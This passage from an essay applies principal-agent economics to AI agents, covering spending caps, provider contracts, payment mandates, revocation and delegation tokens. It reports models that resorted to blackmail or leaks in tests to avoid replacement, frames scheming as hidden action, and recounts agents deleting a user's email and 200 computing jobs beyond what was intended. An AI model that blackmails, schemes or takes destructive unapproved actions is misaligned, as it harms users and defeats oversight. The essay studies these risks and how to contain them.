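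Kolt also finds the other standard remedies weaker than usual. Monitoring is hard when an agent acts faster and more often than a person can follow, and close supervision defeats the purpose of delegating. A second AI agent can monitor the first, but it may have the same faults. The user can always revoke an agent's authority, although this can be disruptive in the middle of important work. Fines, prison and disgrace may not deter an AI agent, because they rely on people caring about money, freedom and reputation.

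One experiment complicates the claim that incentives do not work. Malenfant (2026), in *Moral Hazard in Multi-Agent Language Models*, told models what each choice would earn them and recorded whether they chose accordingly. In the game, an agent can answer an easy question and collect 0.35 points, or it can pay a fee to uncover a hazard that threatens another agent. Uncovering the hazard makes the team succeed. Success is worth one point in total, but the agent that paid the fee receives only a share of it. If the share is s and the fee is f, helping pays off for that agent only when

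s > 0.35 + f

With a fee of 0.10, the agent gains by helping only if its share is above 0.45. At a share of 0.40, it would lose 0.05 points by helping, even though the team as a whole would gain 0.55.

Three models switched from one choice to the other close to the predicted threshold. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol never helped when its share was just too small and always helped when it was just large enough. Anthropic's Fable 5, by contrast, helped in 97.9% of the decisions where helping lost it points, although it had correctly worked out which choice would earn more. In some of its written reasoning, it acknowledged the loss and put the other agent's safety first.

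Stated payoffs can therefore change what a model does, but the effect depends heavily on the model. The points existed only in the text that Malenfant gave the models, so pursuing them is closer to obeying an instruction than to wanting a bonus. An employer can count on most people wanting money, but a user who switches to a new model cannot assume that it will respond to a stated payoff as the old one did.

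### Paying the provider for results

The provider is a company and does respond to money. Providers commonly charge by the token, which is a fragment of text. At $10 per million tokens, a market report that needs 20,000 tokens should cost 20 cents. If the agent uses 200,000, the customer pays $2 and cannot easily tell whether the extra work was necessary. This is hidden action in the classical sense, with the provider in the role of the employee.

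A provider can also gain by doing too little, for example by charging for an expensive model and secretly running a cheaper one. *Adaptive Contracts for Cost-Effective AI Delegation* (Saig, Garbuz and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier research that found this substitution hard to detect from a model's answers alone. A flat monthly fee creates a similar incentive, because every token then costs the provider money.

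Sreenivas and Larson (2026), in *Contracting for LLM Delegation*, work out what happens if the customer pays a share of the result's value instead. The provider secretly chooses a model and a number of tokens, x. Accuracy rises with the number of tokens but levels off:

accuracy = M·(1 − e^(−g·x))

M is the highest accuracy the model can reach, and g measures how quickly it gets there. The provider receives a share s of the value and pays c per token. We can derive the best share in three steps.

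1. The provider adds tokens until the next one costs as much as it earns, which happens when s·M·g·e^(−g·x) = c.
2. Accuracy at that point is M·(1 − t/s), where t = c/(M·g). If the share is below t, the provider does no work at all.
3. The customer keeps (1 − s)·M·(1 − t/s), which is largest when s equals the square root of t.

This gives the best share if the provider has only one model. If it has two, it switches from the cheaper to the better one only when its share passes a threshold. Sreenivas and Larson fitted the formula to two small open models from the Llama family, using a set of mathematics problems. The larger model can reach 82% accuracy and the smaller one 50%, but in their example the larger one costs four times as much per token. The provider switches to the larger model at a share of about 36.7%. The table applies the formulas to these figures, counting each percentage point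 of accuracy as one unit of value.

| Provider's share | Model the provider picks | Accuracy | Value left for the customer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14% | Smaller | 43% | 37 |
| 36% | Smaller | 47% | 30 |
| 37% | Larger | 71% | 44 |
| 60% | Larger | 75% | 30 |

Raising the share from 14% to 36% increases accuracy by only four points and leaves the customer worse off. At 37%, the larger model becomes worthwhile for the provider, and accuracy jumps to 71%. Above that, the customer pays a great deal for small improvements. A customer who tried only low shares would wrongly conclude that paying more was pointless.

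Sreenivas and Larson then had a learning program play the provider for 2,000 rounds, without giving it the fitted values. It switched models at a share of about 41%, reasonably close to the prediction. However, the program's goal was profit, and every question had a known answer that cost nothing to check, which is not true of tasks such as choosing a holiday or writing a market report.

Saig and colleagues study the cost of checking. In their simplest example, a good answer is worth $2 to the customer and costs the provider $1 to produce, but the customer can recognise it only by paying another $1 for an inspection. Production and inspection use up the whole $2, so the customer gains nothing. They propose starting with a cheap check and inspecting closely only when the result justifies it.

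They calculated the best such contract from existing data on three OpenAI models' answers to 805 prompts. The cheap check was whether an answer was longer than 250 characters. The expensive one was a human judgement of whether the answer beat a reference answer by an older model, GPT-4 Turbo. Under the best contract, the customer pays 3 cents for a long answer without further checks. If the answer is short, a human judges it, and the customer pays 47 cents if it wins and nothing if it loses.

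The contract pays more for short answers because GPT-4o Mini, the cheapest of the three models, tended to write longer answers than GPT-4o, the most expensive. Length belongs in the contract for the reason Holmström gave in 1979, because it is evidence of which model the provider chose, which the customer can't see. The contract would make GPT-4o the provider's most profitable option and leave the customer about $1 per answer, 14% more than the next best contract without selective inspection.

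No provider signed this contract, and the result assumes that each winning answer is worth $2 to the customer. A provider might also react by shortening its cheap model's answers, but the shorter answers would still have to satisfy the judge.

In a second study, Saig and colleagues looked at software repairs, where automated tests check the work. When tests were cheap, the customer's best plan was to run more tests on work that had passed every initial test. When tests cost more, it was better to retest work that had failed every initial test, and above a certain price it was best not to retest anything.

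Contracts like these suit large organisations that can negotiate their own terms, such as the big health-care company in Saig and colleagues' example. Someone with a monthly subscription can only choose among the terms on offer. Even if users paid for results, the provider could still collect a commission from a shop.

### When one agent supervises another

In the second phase of Project Vend, Anthropic gave Claudius a manager, another AI agent called Seymour Cash, which set sales targets and ruled on financial decisions. Discounts fell by about 80% and giveaways by half. But Cash approved about eight times as many requests for lenient treatment of customers as it refused. Refunds tripled and store credits doubled, and each refund or credit cost the shop the full price of an item. Anthropic thought the shop might have become profitable despite its manager. Cash ran on the same model as Claudius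 and shared many of its blind spots.

Rauba, Cepenas and van der Schaar (2026) argue in *Multi-Agent Systems Should be Treated as Principal-Agent Problems* that economic theory also applies to groups of AI agents. A typical group has a supervisor that hands out subtasks and combines the results. Each of the other agents sees material that the supervisor does not, because the supervisor can take in only a limited amount of text at once and reading everything would defeat the purpose of dividing the work.

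The problem becomes more serious if the agents have conflicting goals. AI researchers use the word "scheming" for a model that secretly pursues goals of its own, and Rauba and colleagues describe it in economists' terms. They classify a model that misbehaves now and conceals it as a case of hidden action, and one that behaves well until people trust it, and only then pursues its own goals, as a case of hidden information. The remedies would be familiar ones, such as better monitoring, tests that reveal an agent's type and rewards for honest reporting.

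Rauba and colleagues argue that the assumption of a rational economic actor may suit AI agents better than it suits people, because developers train models to optimise. But a supervisor cannot design a reward without knowing what the agent optimises, and Hadfield and Koh doubt that anyone knows this. The evidence for conflicting goals comes largely from simulations in which researchers put models under pressure. In one set of tests, models from every developer tested sometimes resorted to blackmail or leaks when nothing else would prevent their replacement or achieve their goals. These tests show that models can behave this way, but not how often they do so in ordinary use.

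Seymour Cash needed a different remedy because the manager and the shopkeeper were both too generous, rather than at odds with each other. A supervisor built on a different model might have caught more of the mistakes, but rival models agreed about wealthy travellers, which suggests that such a supervisor would still have missed some.

The economist Robin Hanson has applied principal-agent theory to the fear that advanced AI could ruin the people who rely on it. He asks how much agents take in agency rents, which are whatever they gain beyond the minimum that would secure their services. Economists' models usually produce modest rents, and Hanson regards this as strong evidence against a catastrophe.

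The evidence is weaker than it looks because most of these models assume that the principal knows every action open to the agent and that someone can enforce the contract. Very few include an agent cleverer than its principal. A catastrophe also might not require large rents. The AI researcher Paul Christiano, whose scenario Hanson was criticising, expects AI systems to earn ordinary rents at first and to become dangerous later, if they use their accumulated wealth and influence in a conflict with people.

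The assumption that the principal knows every possible action can fail for small tasks too. A user can forbid only what she has thought of, and few employers would think to forbid the manager of a snack shop from trading onion futures.

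## How large an agent's discretion should be

A user can list what an agent may do and forbid everything else. Economists call the choice of that list the delegation problem. The principal chooses the list, and the agent, who knows more about the situation, takes whichever permitted action it prefers. Bengt Holmström began the study of this problem in his 1977 doctoral thesis and in *On The Theory of Delegation* (1984). The principal in this theory does not pay for results, which suits AI agents because a limit on actions works whether or not the agent wants money.

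Armstrong (1995), in *Delegation and Discretion*, uses speed limits to introduce the problem. Drivers can see the traffic and the weather and know how well they drive, while in practice the government can base the limit only on the type of road. The limit restrains reckless drivers, but it also slows safe ones on a clear day. A spending cap involves the same trade-off and is simple enough to work out exactly.

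### The best spending cap

Suppose a user lets an AI agent book her flights. The right amount to spend on a trip, t, depends on timetables, connections and baggage fees, which only the agent has looked up. We measure t in thousands of dollars and assume it is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. The agent prefers to spend b more than t. The user's loss is the square of the difference between what the agent spends and t, so a $200 mistake counts four times as much as a $100 one. She sets a cap, c, on what the agent can spend, and the best cap depends on how the agent responds to it.

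1. As long as t + b is below the cap, the agent spends t + b. It overspends by b, and the loss is b².
2. Once t rises above c − b, the agent would like more than the cap allows, so it spends exactly c. The loss is then (c − t)².
3. Averaging over all values of t gives an expected loss of b²·(c − b) + [b³ + (1 − c)³]/3.
4. The slope of this expression with respect to c is b² − (1 − c)², which is zero when 1 − c equals b.

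c = 1 − b

With this cap, the expected loss is b² − (4/3)b³ for b up to 1/2. Without a cap, it is b². If the user instead ignores the agent's knowledge and fixes one amount for every trip, her best choice is 1/2 and her expected loss is 1/12.

If the bias is $200, roughly the price gap between the flights that Gemini 2.5 Flash recommended to rich and poor users, the best cap is $800. The expected loss with that cap is 0.029, compared with 0.040 for no cap and 0.083 for a fixed $500.

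The $800 cap affects every trip that should cost more than $600. It reduces overspending on trips that should cost between $600 and $800, but gives the agent too little for trips that should cost more than $800. On average, the affected trips should cost exactly $800. If that average were higher, the user would gain by raising the cap.

A user might try something more elaborate, such as allowing fares up to $400 or from $600 to $800 but nothing in between. Melumad and Shibano (1991) proved in *Communication in Settings with No Transfers* that such a gap does not help when the principal knows the bias and losses grow with the square of the error. Tanner (2018) gives a simple reason in *Optimal Delegation under Unknown Bias*. An agent that would have spent between $400 and $600 now has to spend one or the other. It still overspends by $200 on average, but the error on a given trip can be anything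 from $100 to $300, and squared losses make varying errors worse than a constant error with the same average.

The $800 figure depends on every amount being equally likely, but the case for a cap is more general. In *Relational delegation* (2007), Alonso and Matouschek found that a cap is best for any smooth distribution of needs if the bias is small. In *Optimal delegation* (2008), they gave conditions under which the principal should allow one unbroken range of choices, and showed that these conditions hold when the two parties' preferences are close enough.

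### More bias, less room; more knowledge, more room

The best cap falls as the bias grows.

| Agent's bias | Best cap | Expected loss with the cap | Expected loss with no cap |
|---|---|---|---|
| $100 | $900 | 0.009 | 0.010 |
| $200 | $800 | 0.029 | 0.040 |
| $300 | $700 | 0.054 | 0.090 |
| $400 | $600 | 0.075 | 0.160 |
| $500 | $500 | 0.083 | 0.250 |

An agent with a bias of $500 wants at least $500 for every trip, so it always spends exactly the cap, just as if the user had fixed the amount herself. Holmström's 1984 paper shows more generally that an agent whose preferences are closer to the principal's should get more discretion.

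The more an agent knows about the task that the user doesn't, the more discretion it should have. Suppose the user already knows that a trip should cost between $400 and $600. If she fixes the amount at $500, she is never off by more than $100, whereas an agent with a $200 bias and no cap overspends by $200 every time. In this model, discretion is worth granting only when the range of plausible needs is more than twice the bias, which here means more than $400.

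*Persuasion, Delegation, and Private Information in Algorithm-Assisted Decisions* (2024) describes exceptions in which a principal who delegates does worse after the agent becomes better informed. This happens only when she was already undecided about whether to delegate, and she can avoid the loss by choosing for herself.

Companies seem to set limits roughly as the theory predicts. Lo, Dessein and colleagues (2016), in *Price Delegation and Performance Pay*, surveyed 261 makers of industrial equipment and asked each about one salesperson. These salespeople could offer a discount up to a set limit, say 10%, without consulting a manager. They earned a share of revenue rather than profit, which tempted them to sell too cheaply. Firms gave larger limits to salespeople with more experience and ability. They gave smaller limits where demand or technology changed quickly, which Lo and colleagues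 attribute to head office knowing more about such trends than its sales staff. There was weaker evidence that firms also set larger limits when customers differ widely. Because the survey was taken at one time, it can show only correlations.

### When approval becomes a formality

A user who keeps every decision for herself and lets the agent only make recommendations may have less control than she thinks. Aghion and Tirole (1997), in *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations*, distinguish formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, effective control over what happens. A manager who knows little about the alternatives does best to accept a subordinate's proposal, because her own choice might be worse. The subordinate then has real authority, although the manager could overrule him.

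Suppose a user looks into 10% of purchases closely enough to choose for herself, and the agent finds something suitable in 90% of the rest. She then decides 10% of the purchases, the agent decides 81%, and the remaining 9% are never made. She approves every purchase, including the ones the agent decided. If she stops reading the requests after a thousand approvals, the share she decides falls to almost nothing, and she has handed her authority to the agent without deciding to.

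This may still be sensible. Let B be the value to the user of her favourite option, and let the agent's favourite be worth a fraction α of that to her. If she is informed with probability E and the agent with probability e, her expected gain before counting her own time is

E·B + (1 − E)·e·α·B

With B at $100, α at 0.8 and the probabilities above, she gains $74.80 per purchase. If she stops checking altogether, she gains $72, and the time she saves is probably worth more than the $2.80 she loses. If α is only 0.3, stopping reduces her gain from $34.30 to $27.

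Aghion and Tirole assume that the subordinate's preferred option always has some value to the principal. But an AI agent that has misread a page or fallen for a fake shop can propose a purchase that, if approved, leaves the user worse off than buying nothing.

Their main argument for giving away formal authority is also weaker for software. An employee whose manager may overrule him has less reason to research the options, so letting him decide encourages initiative. An AI agent has no obvious reason to research the options less thoroughly when its user might overrule it.

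One compromise is to let the agent act without permission but allow the principal to reverse its decision at a cost. She then intervenes only when a mistake is worse than the cost of undoing it. This suits purchases that are cheap to return much better than it suits sending email.

### Limiting what the agent knows

A user can also limit how much information an agent gets. In *Friend or Foe*, Fudenberg and Liang (2025) ask how much to tell an AI that may be aligned, wanting what its user wants, or misaligned, which in their model means wanting the exact opposite.

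In their medical example, a hospital knows that 30% of its patients need a risky treatment, but not which ones. It gains a point for treating a patient who needs it, loses a point for treating one who doesn't, and scores nothing for leaving a patient untreated. The hospital can tell the AI more about the patients, such as their diet or recent travel, without knowing how this relates to the illness. The AI reports the relationship, and the hospital treats any group in which at least half the patients need treatment according to the report. A misaligned AI can lie, but the hospital would notice if the report were inconsistent with the 30% figure.

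Suppose the new information singles out 10% of patients. At best, all of them need treatment and the hospital gains 10 points per 100 patients. At worst, none do and it loses 10. The AI cannot get the other 90% treated, because a claim that half of them need it would imply that at least 45% of all patients do. Like a spending cap, the size of the group therefore limits both the harm and the benefit. Singling out another 1% of patients adds one point to the best case and subtracts one from the worst. The hospital should single out the full 30% if it thinks the AI is more likely to be aligned than not, and tell the AI nothing if it thinks misalignment is more likely.

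The protection is weaker when the hospital's own figures are less informative. Suppose 40% of patients need treatment and the information splits all patients into groups of 40% and 60%. A misaligned AI can match the hospital's figure by reporting that two thirds of the larger group need treatment and nobody in the smaller one does. The hospital then treats 60% of patients, possibly none of whom need it, while the most it could have gained was 40 points. A hospital that puts the chance of misalignment between a third and a half should instead single out just under 20% of patients, which limits both the gain and the loss to about 20 points.

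Few AI agents are likely to have goals exactly opposite to their users', so these are worst cases. The bound also relies on the hospital having reliable statistics to check the AI's report against, and someone booking a flight seldom has anything comparable. Withholding information from the agent can still help that person, as it did when researchers hid users' finances from shopping agents.

### When nobody knows the bias

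The formula for the cap requires the AI agent's bias, which a user rarely knows. Suppose the bias is equally likely to be zero or $400. If the user knew that the bias was $200, the average of the two, the best cap would be $800. Under uncertainty, step 4 instead sets (1 − c)² equal to the average of the squared biases, which gives a cap of about $717. The cap is lower because squared losses give extra weight to the possible $400 overspend, so uncertainty about the agent is itself a reason for a tighter limit. Armstrong likewise found that a greater risk of an untrustworthy agent calls for less discretion.

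Tanner proved that when losses grow with the square of the error, the user should set one cap, whatever the agent's bias turns out to be. Offering the agent several sets of limits to learn its bias from the one it picks does not help her in that case, but it can when losses rise less steeply.

She may not know how often she will need an expensive flight, either. *Delegation without Priors* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) looks for the rule with the smallest worst-case loss. It shows that if the bias is no more than half the range, no fixed set of limits beats letting the agent spend anything up to the full $1,000. Any rule that lets the agent respond to the trip leaves at least one case in which it overspends by the whole bias or more. The user can do better only by drawing the limits at random, which few shoppers would want. Scaled to the flight, the paper's example has a bias of $500. Fixing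 the fare at $250 one time in three, and otherwise allowing anything from $500 to $1,000, reduces the worst expected loss from 0.25 to about 0.19.

An agent's bias can also vary with the task, which is a reason to set separate limits. *Minimal Oversight* (Azevedo, 2026) proposes a ceiling on delegated authority for each class of task, based on how well the agent does that task before anyone corrects its work. But separate caps can leave some of the agent's knowledge unused. *Optimal Delegation in a Multidimensional World* (2022) gives an example with two decisions in which the principal does better by making the agent's options on one depend on its choice on the other, though the best such rule is more complicated than a cap on the total.

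A bigger difficulty is that a cap can't correct underspending. An agent that underspends by $200 never tries to spend more than $800, so an $800 cap has no effect on it, even if it keeps booking flights with overnight connections. The user would need to set a minimum standard instead, just as Claudius, the shopkeeping agent, needed minimum prices. If an agent is as likely to spend $200 too little as $200 too much, the best cap is still $800, but it removes only half as much loss as it would for an agent that always overspends.

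### What a cap still guarantees

A spending cap limits the damage even if the user knows nothing about the agent's bias. If she allows $800 a month and the payment company enforces the limit, the agent cannot spend more of her money than that, even if it is biased, confused or scammed.

How well a spending cap limits losses depends on what it counts. With a limit of $800 per purchase, an agent could still spend $8,000 over ten purchases. With an $800 monthly limit that renews automatically, an unnoticed fault could cost $9,600 over a year. Neither limit covers harm that does not involve the card, such as a missed meeting or a confidential email sent to the wrong person.

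A cap also doesn't ensure good choices below it. With a $200 bias and an $800 cap, the agent still overspends by the full $200 on the 60% of trips that should cost less than $600. The average overspend falls only from $200 to $120.

The cap that works best on average may also be more than the user can afford to lose. If a wasted $800 would leave her unable to pay the rent, she should set a lower cap and accept that the agent will sometimes miss a flight worth buying. She can judge what she can afford without knowing anything about the agent. A parent who puts $100 on a teenager's card has probably made the same judgement, without estimating the teenager's bias.

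## Permissions with limits, expiry and cancellation

A spending cap protects the user only if the agent cannot get around it, and that depends on the access the user gives it. Most parents would rather give a teenager a card with $100 on it than share the password to the family's bank account and ask them to spend no more than $100, even if they trusted the teenager completely. People who use AI agents have the same choice, and some of them share their passwords with the agent.

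### Why banks object to shared passwords

In October 2026 Bank of America emailed its customers urging them never to share their username and password with another person or an outside service, including AI tools, according to Slashdot's *Bank of America Kindly Asks That You Don't Share Your Password* (2026). Customers who share them with an agent anyway may be responsible for what it does, although Keverenge's *Bank of America is begging customers not to hand their passwords* (2026) notes that consumer protections still apply. CBS News' *AI agents are roaming around consumers' bank accounts* reported the same month that banks had detected personal AI agents inside customers' accounts.

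A password gives full access to an account. A user who shares hers so that an agent can check whether a bill has gone out may also be letting it move her savings, add a payee or change her contact details. The bank cannot tell which of these actions she intended, because they all appear under her name. Сизов (2026), in *Bank of America*, an article on a Ukrainian news site, adds that the bank may mistake the agent for a thief and lock the customer out, and that a security flaw in the agent could leak the password to criminals.

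### Cards and tokens made for one job

Payment companies offer agents credentials with far less power. A credential is data that a system accepts as proof of identity or authority. Its scope is the set of limits on what it permits, such as an amount, a merchant or an end date.

After each approval, Stripe's Link service releases a one-time card number that works for a single payment. Shops process it like an ordinary card, so they need no new technology. Link can also release a payment token, which suits sellers whose systems take payments directly from software. Hill explains that the user first connects the agent to her Link wallet through OAuth, a standard way of giving an app access to an account without revealing the password. The agent therefore has lasting permission to request money but can spend it only briefly after each approval.

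Visa and Mastercard issue substitute card numbers, called network tokens. These limit the damage from a leak because the card network can block a token without replacing the customer's card.

A shop that receives a valid card or token can expect payment, but learns little about what the customer asked for. Luitel (2026), in *Google can track exactly how your agent spends your money*, gives the example of a user who tells an agent to find a shirt for less than $30 but not to buy it. The agent buys one anyway, using access to her shop account that she may have approved weeks earlier. The shop sees valid access and completes the order, because the instruction not to buy never left the agent provider's systems.

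In autumn 2026 EMVCo, the technical body that manages chip card standards, published a draft framework for payments by agents. PYMNTS's *EMVCo Framework Targets Consumer Intent in Agentic Payments* (2026) explains that the framework would let shops, banks and card networks see what the consumer had authorised, information they do not routinely share today.

### One purchase, from instruction to payment

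Google's Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) already has a format for this information. Google announced AP2 in September 2025 and has since donated it to the FIDO Alliance, an industry body that develops sign-in standards. The protocol is built around the mandate, a checkable record of what a user has authorised an agent to do.

Suppose a user wants a limited-edition pair of sneakers that goes on sale while she is in a meeting. She will pay up to $200, at one particular shop, within the next hour. AP2's *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation* includes a sample with matching terms, which sets out the purchase roughly as follows.

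1. The agent drafts two "open" mandates. One lists the sneakers and the shop, and the other sets the $200 maximum and the permitted payee.
2. A screen run by ordinary software, with no language model involved, shows the user these terms. She confirms them, for example with a fingerprint, and the software adds a digital signature. Anyone can check the signature, and any later change to the terms makes it invalid.
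3. The user goes to her meeting. The agent finds the sneakers for $199 and puts them in a basket, and the shop sends back a signed list of the items and the total.
4. The agent signs two "closed" mandates for this exact basket. The user's open mandates name the agent's signing key, so another agent cannot use them.
5. The agent sends the payment mandates to the credential provider, such as the company that runs the user's wallet. If the purchase fits her terms, the credential provider issues a payment token.
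6. The agent gives the token and the checkout mandates to the shop, which compares the basket with the user's terms and requests payment.
7. The shop's payment processor confirms that the token belongs to this basket, and the bank that issued the card approves the payment. The shop and the processor return signed receipts.

Five parties can stop the purchase.

| Who checks | What they look at | If it fails |
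|---|---|---|
| The user | Whether the terms match what she wants | She does not sign |
| The credential provider, sometimes with the card network | Amount, payee, card and dates | The agent gets no payment token |
| The shop | Items, and whether the basket is the one it signed | The shop rejects the order or asks the user to return |
| The payment processor | Whether the token fits this basket | The processor refuses the payment |
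| The card's issuer | The usual signs of fraud | The issuer declines or asks the user to verify the payment |

AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)* treats the agent as a potential attacker. It requires the companies involved to run their checks in deterministic code, which always gives the same answer to the same input, even if they use language models for other work. If a web page tricked the agent into ordering a $900 television, the checks would reject the order because neither the item nor the price fits the mandate.

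According to the documentation of UCP, a related shopping standard, the checkout mandate protects the business and the payment mandate protects the funds. Keeping the two mandates separate can also help hide the $200 limit from the shop, which might otherwise charge exactly $200.

In one version of the system, the agent's provider produces the signature in step 2 for the user after she confirms, instead of her signing with her own key. The shop then has to trust the provider, which matters if the provider earns money from the sale.

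Mandates can also cover repeated purchases. Suppose the user allows $100 a month for pet food, up to 12 times, with a total budget of $1,000. An agent that spends the full $100 every month will exhaust the budget after ten payments. AP2's total budget keeps the monthly limit from renewing forever, but it works only if someone adds up all the payments made under the mandate, which a shop that sees only its own sales cannot do.

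### Why an instruction is weaker than a limit

Summer Yue, who works on AI safety and alignment at Meta, told her OpenClaw agent to ask for confirmation before acting. This worked for weeks in a test inbox. When she moved the agent to her real inbox, it lost the instruction and deleted all her email, Goldman (2026) reports in *AI agents that do your work while you sleep sound great*. Yue ran to the computer hosting the agent, and later called the episode a rookie mistake.

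An instruction of this kind is text that the model reads along with everything else. The model has to retain it, recognise that it applies and follow it, and if any of these steps fails, the agent can still delete messages. If Yue's email service had let the agent read and label messages but not delete them, losing the instruction would not have led to deleted emails.

In the talk behind Malhotra (2026), *Give the Agent a Budget, Not a Token*, Sachin Malhotra, an engineer at Anthropic, estimated that one instruction in an agent's guidance file worked about 80% of the time. It told the agent to look for a common cause before investigating similar failures separately, so ignoring it only wasted effort. An instruction not to delete anything might work better. But if it also worked 80% of the time, and each occasion were independent, the chance of the agent obeying it ten times in a row would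 be only 0.8^10, or about 11%.

Malhotra's team routes its agents' requests through a proxy, a separate program between the agent and the systems it acts on. The proxy counts deletions and blocks any above the limit. It doesn't process the agent's reasons, so neither a clever argument nor a malicious web page can get more deletions through. But like a spending cap, it can't assess whether a deletion is sensible, so Malhotra also uses written instructions to explain what the agent should do. The proxy limits the damage when the agent does something else.

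### Budgets that count more than money

Malhotra learned this from a cleanup agent that was supposed to delete computing jobs nobody needed. One step returned an empty result, which removed the filter and selected every job. The agent deleted about 200 jobs in 90 seconds, including long training runs, and disrupted the work of roughly 20 engineers. It had permission for every deletion because it was using Malhotra's own access token, the data that proves a program is allowed to use a system.

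Removing the agent's power to delete would have left Malhotra to clear unwanted jobs himself. He instead proposes a budget based on how much an agent can do, how quickly, what it can undo and who will notice.

A neighbouring team at Anthropic now limits deletions to a fixed number per hour for each kind of resource in each area of the system. People can override the limit, but agents can't. The cleanup agent was deleting more than two jobs a second, so a limit of 30 an hour would have blocked it after about 14 seconds, with 30 jobs deleted instead of 200. But the allowance refills, so if the agent kept trying and nobody noticed, it would pass 200 deletions about six hours later. An hourly limit mainly gives people time to react, so it needs an alert as well.

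An alert can also reveal problems that no single action would show. Another of the team's agents opens an investigation whenever a test job fails. One morning it opened far more than usual, which triggered an alert. Each investigation looked reasonable on its own, but dozens of the failures came from a single fault.

Two actions that look almost identical can need different permissions because one is easier to reverse. Malhotra's agents may switch a software test back on, but not off. If switching a test on is a mistake, it fails visibly and someone can switch it off again. Switching one off by mistake could let a bug reach customers while everything appears normal. His general rule is that a second person must approve any action that the agent can't undo by itself, or that would cause unacceptable damage if the agent got it wrong.

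A user could give a shopping agent separate limits for refundable and nonrefundable purchases, such as $800 for refundable hotel bookings and $100 for nonrefundable ones. A single spending cap would treat a $300 booking of either kind the same, although a mistake with the nonrefundable one costs far more. Archiving and deleting email differ in a similar way, because deletion is harder to undo.

Enforcing any budget also requires knowing which agent is acting. An agent that could choose its own name could use up the allowance for "Sachin" and get a new one as "Sachin two". In Malhotra's system, the proxy attaches the name, and any jobs the agent starts inherit it. AP2 similarly ties a mandate to one agent's signing key.

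Malhotra does not compare accidents before and after these changes, so their effect is hard to measure. His team also works inside one company that controls the agents, the proxy and the computers. A personal agent that books flights, sends email and buys groceries deals with several companies, none of which sees its total activity.

### What cancellation stops

Cancelling a permission affects only what an agent does next. A parent who blocks a teenager's card prevents the next purchase, but still has to return the sneakers bought that morning. The same limitation applies to AI agents, and there is less time to act. The cleanup agent deleted 200 jobs in 90 seconds, and many people would take longer than that to find the right settings page.

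New requests fail once every service that receives them has been notified of the cancellation. Cancelling does not undo what the agent has already finished, such as sending an email. An order may be only partly complete, with the payment approved but the parcel still in the warehouse. The user then needs to contact the shop as well as block the card.

She also has to find every credential the agent holds. Cancelling one may leave others working.

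| What the user gave | How she withdraws it | What may remain |
|---|---|---|
| A password | Change it | Open sessions, and any changes the agent made to the account |
| A connection to an account | Disconnect the agent | Access tokens that have not expired, and cards already released |
| A one-time card | Cancel it before the agent uses it | The connection that lets the agent ask for another |
| A signed mandate | Withdraw it, or let it expire | A payment token issued under it |

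The access used to pay for Luitel's unwanted shirt belongs in the second row. The user may have forgotten about it, and her latest instruction didn't cancel it.

An expiry date helps because it does not rely on the user remembering to cancel. A digital signature remains valid after the user changes her mind, so a company that checks only the signature and the terms will continue to accept a withdrawn mandate. The company has to check a current record of cancellations to catch the withdrawal, but it can read an expiry date in the mandate. AP2 recommends the shortest period that lets the agent finish the task, which is one hour in the sneaker example. This works less well for a user who wants an agent to wait months for a price to fall.

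Reversing a purchase is a separate matter because the shop has to accept a return or the bank has to uphold a dispute. AP2's mandates and receipts can serve as evidence, but Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026) point out in *Intelligent AI Delegation* that the protocol has no mechanism for taking money back. The user has to go through a separate dispute process, and who pays depends on who is liable.

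In July 2026 US Senator Mark Warner introduced the AI AGENT Act, which covers agents that act for users under authority that is transparent, documented, limited and revocable. According to Luitel, the bill would generally require these agents to record their actions as they happen. A user who cancelled an agent's authority could then at least find out what it had already done.

### When one agent passes work to another

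Cancelling an agent's authority is harder once the agent has shared it. Suppose a software agent that books travel asks one specialist agent to find flights and another to find a hotel. If it gives both of them its own credentials, the hotel agent can also buy flights and read whatever the first agent can read.

Tomašev and colleagues at Google DeepMind argue that each time an agent delegates part of a task, it should pass on only the access that part requires. In their example, an agent with access to a user's online files gives another agent a token that grants read-only access to one project folder. If an attacker takes over the second agent, the damage is limited to that folder.

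They suggest building such tokens on macaroons, an existing design in which each holder can add restrictions but not remove them. The design relies on a function that is easy to calculate but practically impossible to reverse.

1. The service that holds the files has a secret key, k. It gives the first agent a permission along with a code, s₀ = H(k, permission).
2. The first agent adds a restriction, such as "read only", and calculates a new code, s₁ = H(s₀, restriction).
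3. It passes on the permission, the restriction and s₁, but keeps s₀ to itself.
4. The second agent can add another restriction in the same way. To remove the first one it would need s₀, which it cannot work out from s₁.
5. When the second agent asks for a file, the service uses k to repeat the calculation. It refuses the request if the codes differ or the request breaks a restriction.

When an agent shares its budget with other agents, their combined spending must also stay within that budget. Suppose the travel agent has $5,000 and gives three other agents limits of $3,000 each. Each limit is lower than the original, but together the three agents could spend $9,000. To prevent this, the travel agent has to divide the $5,000 between them, or someone has to keep a running total of what all three spend.

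Restrictions on a token also do not show whether the next agent is competent. An agent may know how to book hotels and still be a poor judge of other agents. Tomašev and colleagues therefore suggest separate limits on what an agent may pass on, and in some cases an outside check first. If an agent's reputation drops suddenly or its behaviour looks suspicious, they would cancel its active tokens along the whole chain at once. In long chains, they would require an agent at certain points either to accept full liability for everything that follows or to stop and ask the user for new authority.

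These are design proposals, and Tomašev and colleagues report no trials of them. Version 0.2 of AP2 does not cover passing mandates between agents. In the shirt example, Luitel forbids the agent to pass its authority to buy to anyone else, a rule that would suit most small purchases.

### What a $5,000 limit cannot express

Wagman imagines asking an agent to plan a family holiday for no more than $5,000. The agent books nonrefundable flights for the wrong weekend and a hotel 40 minutes from the beach. It also accepts a counteroffer from the airline's own agent that removes the checked bags without making this clear. The user authorised every payment, and every company delivered what the agent ordered.

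Suppose the flights cost $2,300 and the hotel $2,400. The $4,700 total is within the limit, so a card check would allow both bookings, even if the card were restricted to airlines and hotels.

The limit may have contributed to the bad choice. If a hotel on the beach costs $2,900, the total comes to $5,200, and an agent given only the limit has to reject the hotel. The family might have preferred to take an inconvenient flight that saved $200, or to pay the extra. Wagman wants mandates to record priorities and acceptable trade-offs like these, along with conditions under which the agent must ask, such as "nothing nonrefundable without asking me".

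| What went wrong | A term that could prevent it | Who could check it |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong weekend | Exact travel dates | The airline and the hotel |
| Nonrefundable flights | Ask before any nonrefundable purchase | The airline |
| Hotel far from the beach | No more than ten minutes' walk from the beach | Anyone with a reliable map and the hotel's address |
| No checked bags | Two checked bags, and ask before dropping either | The airline |

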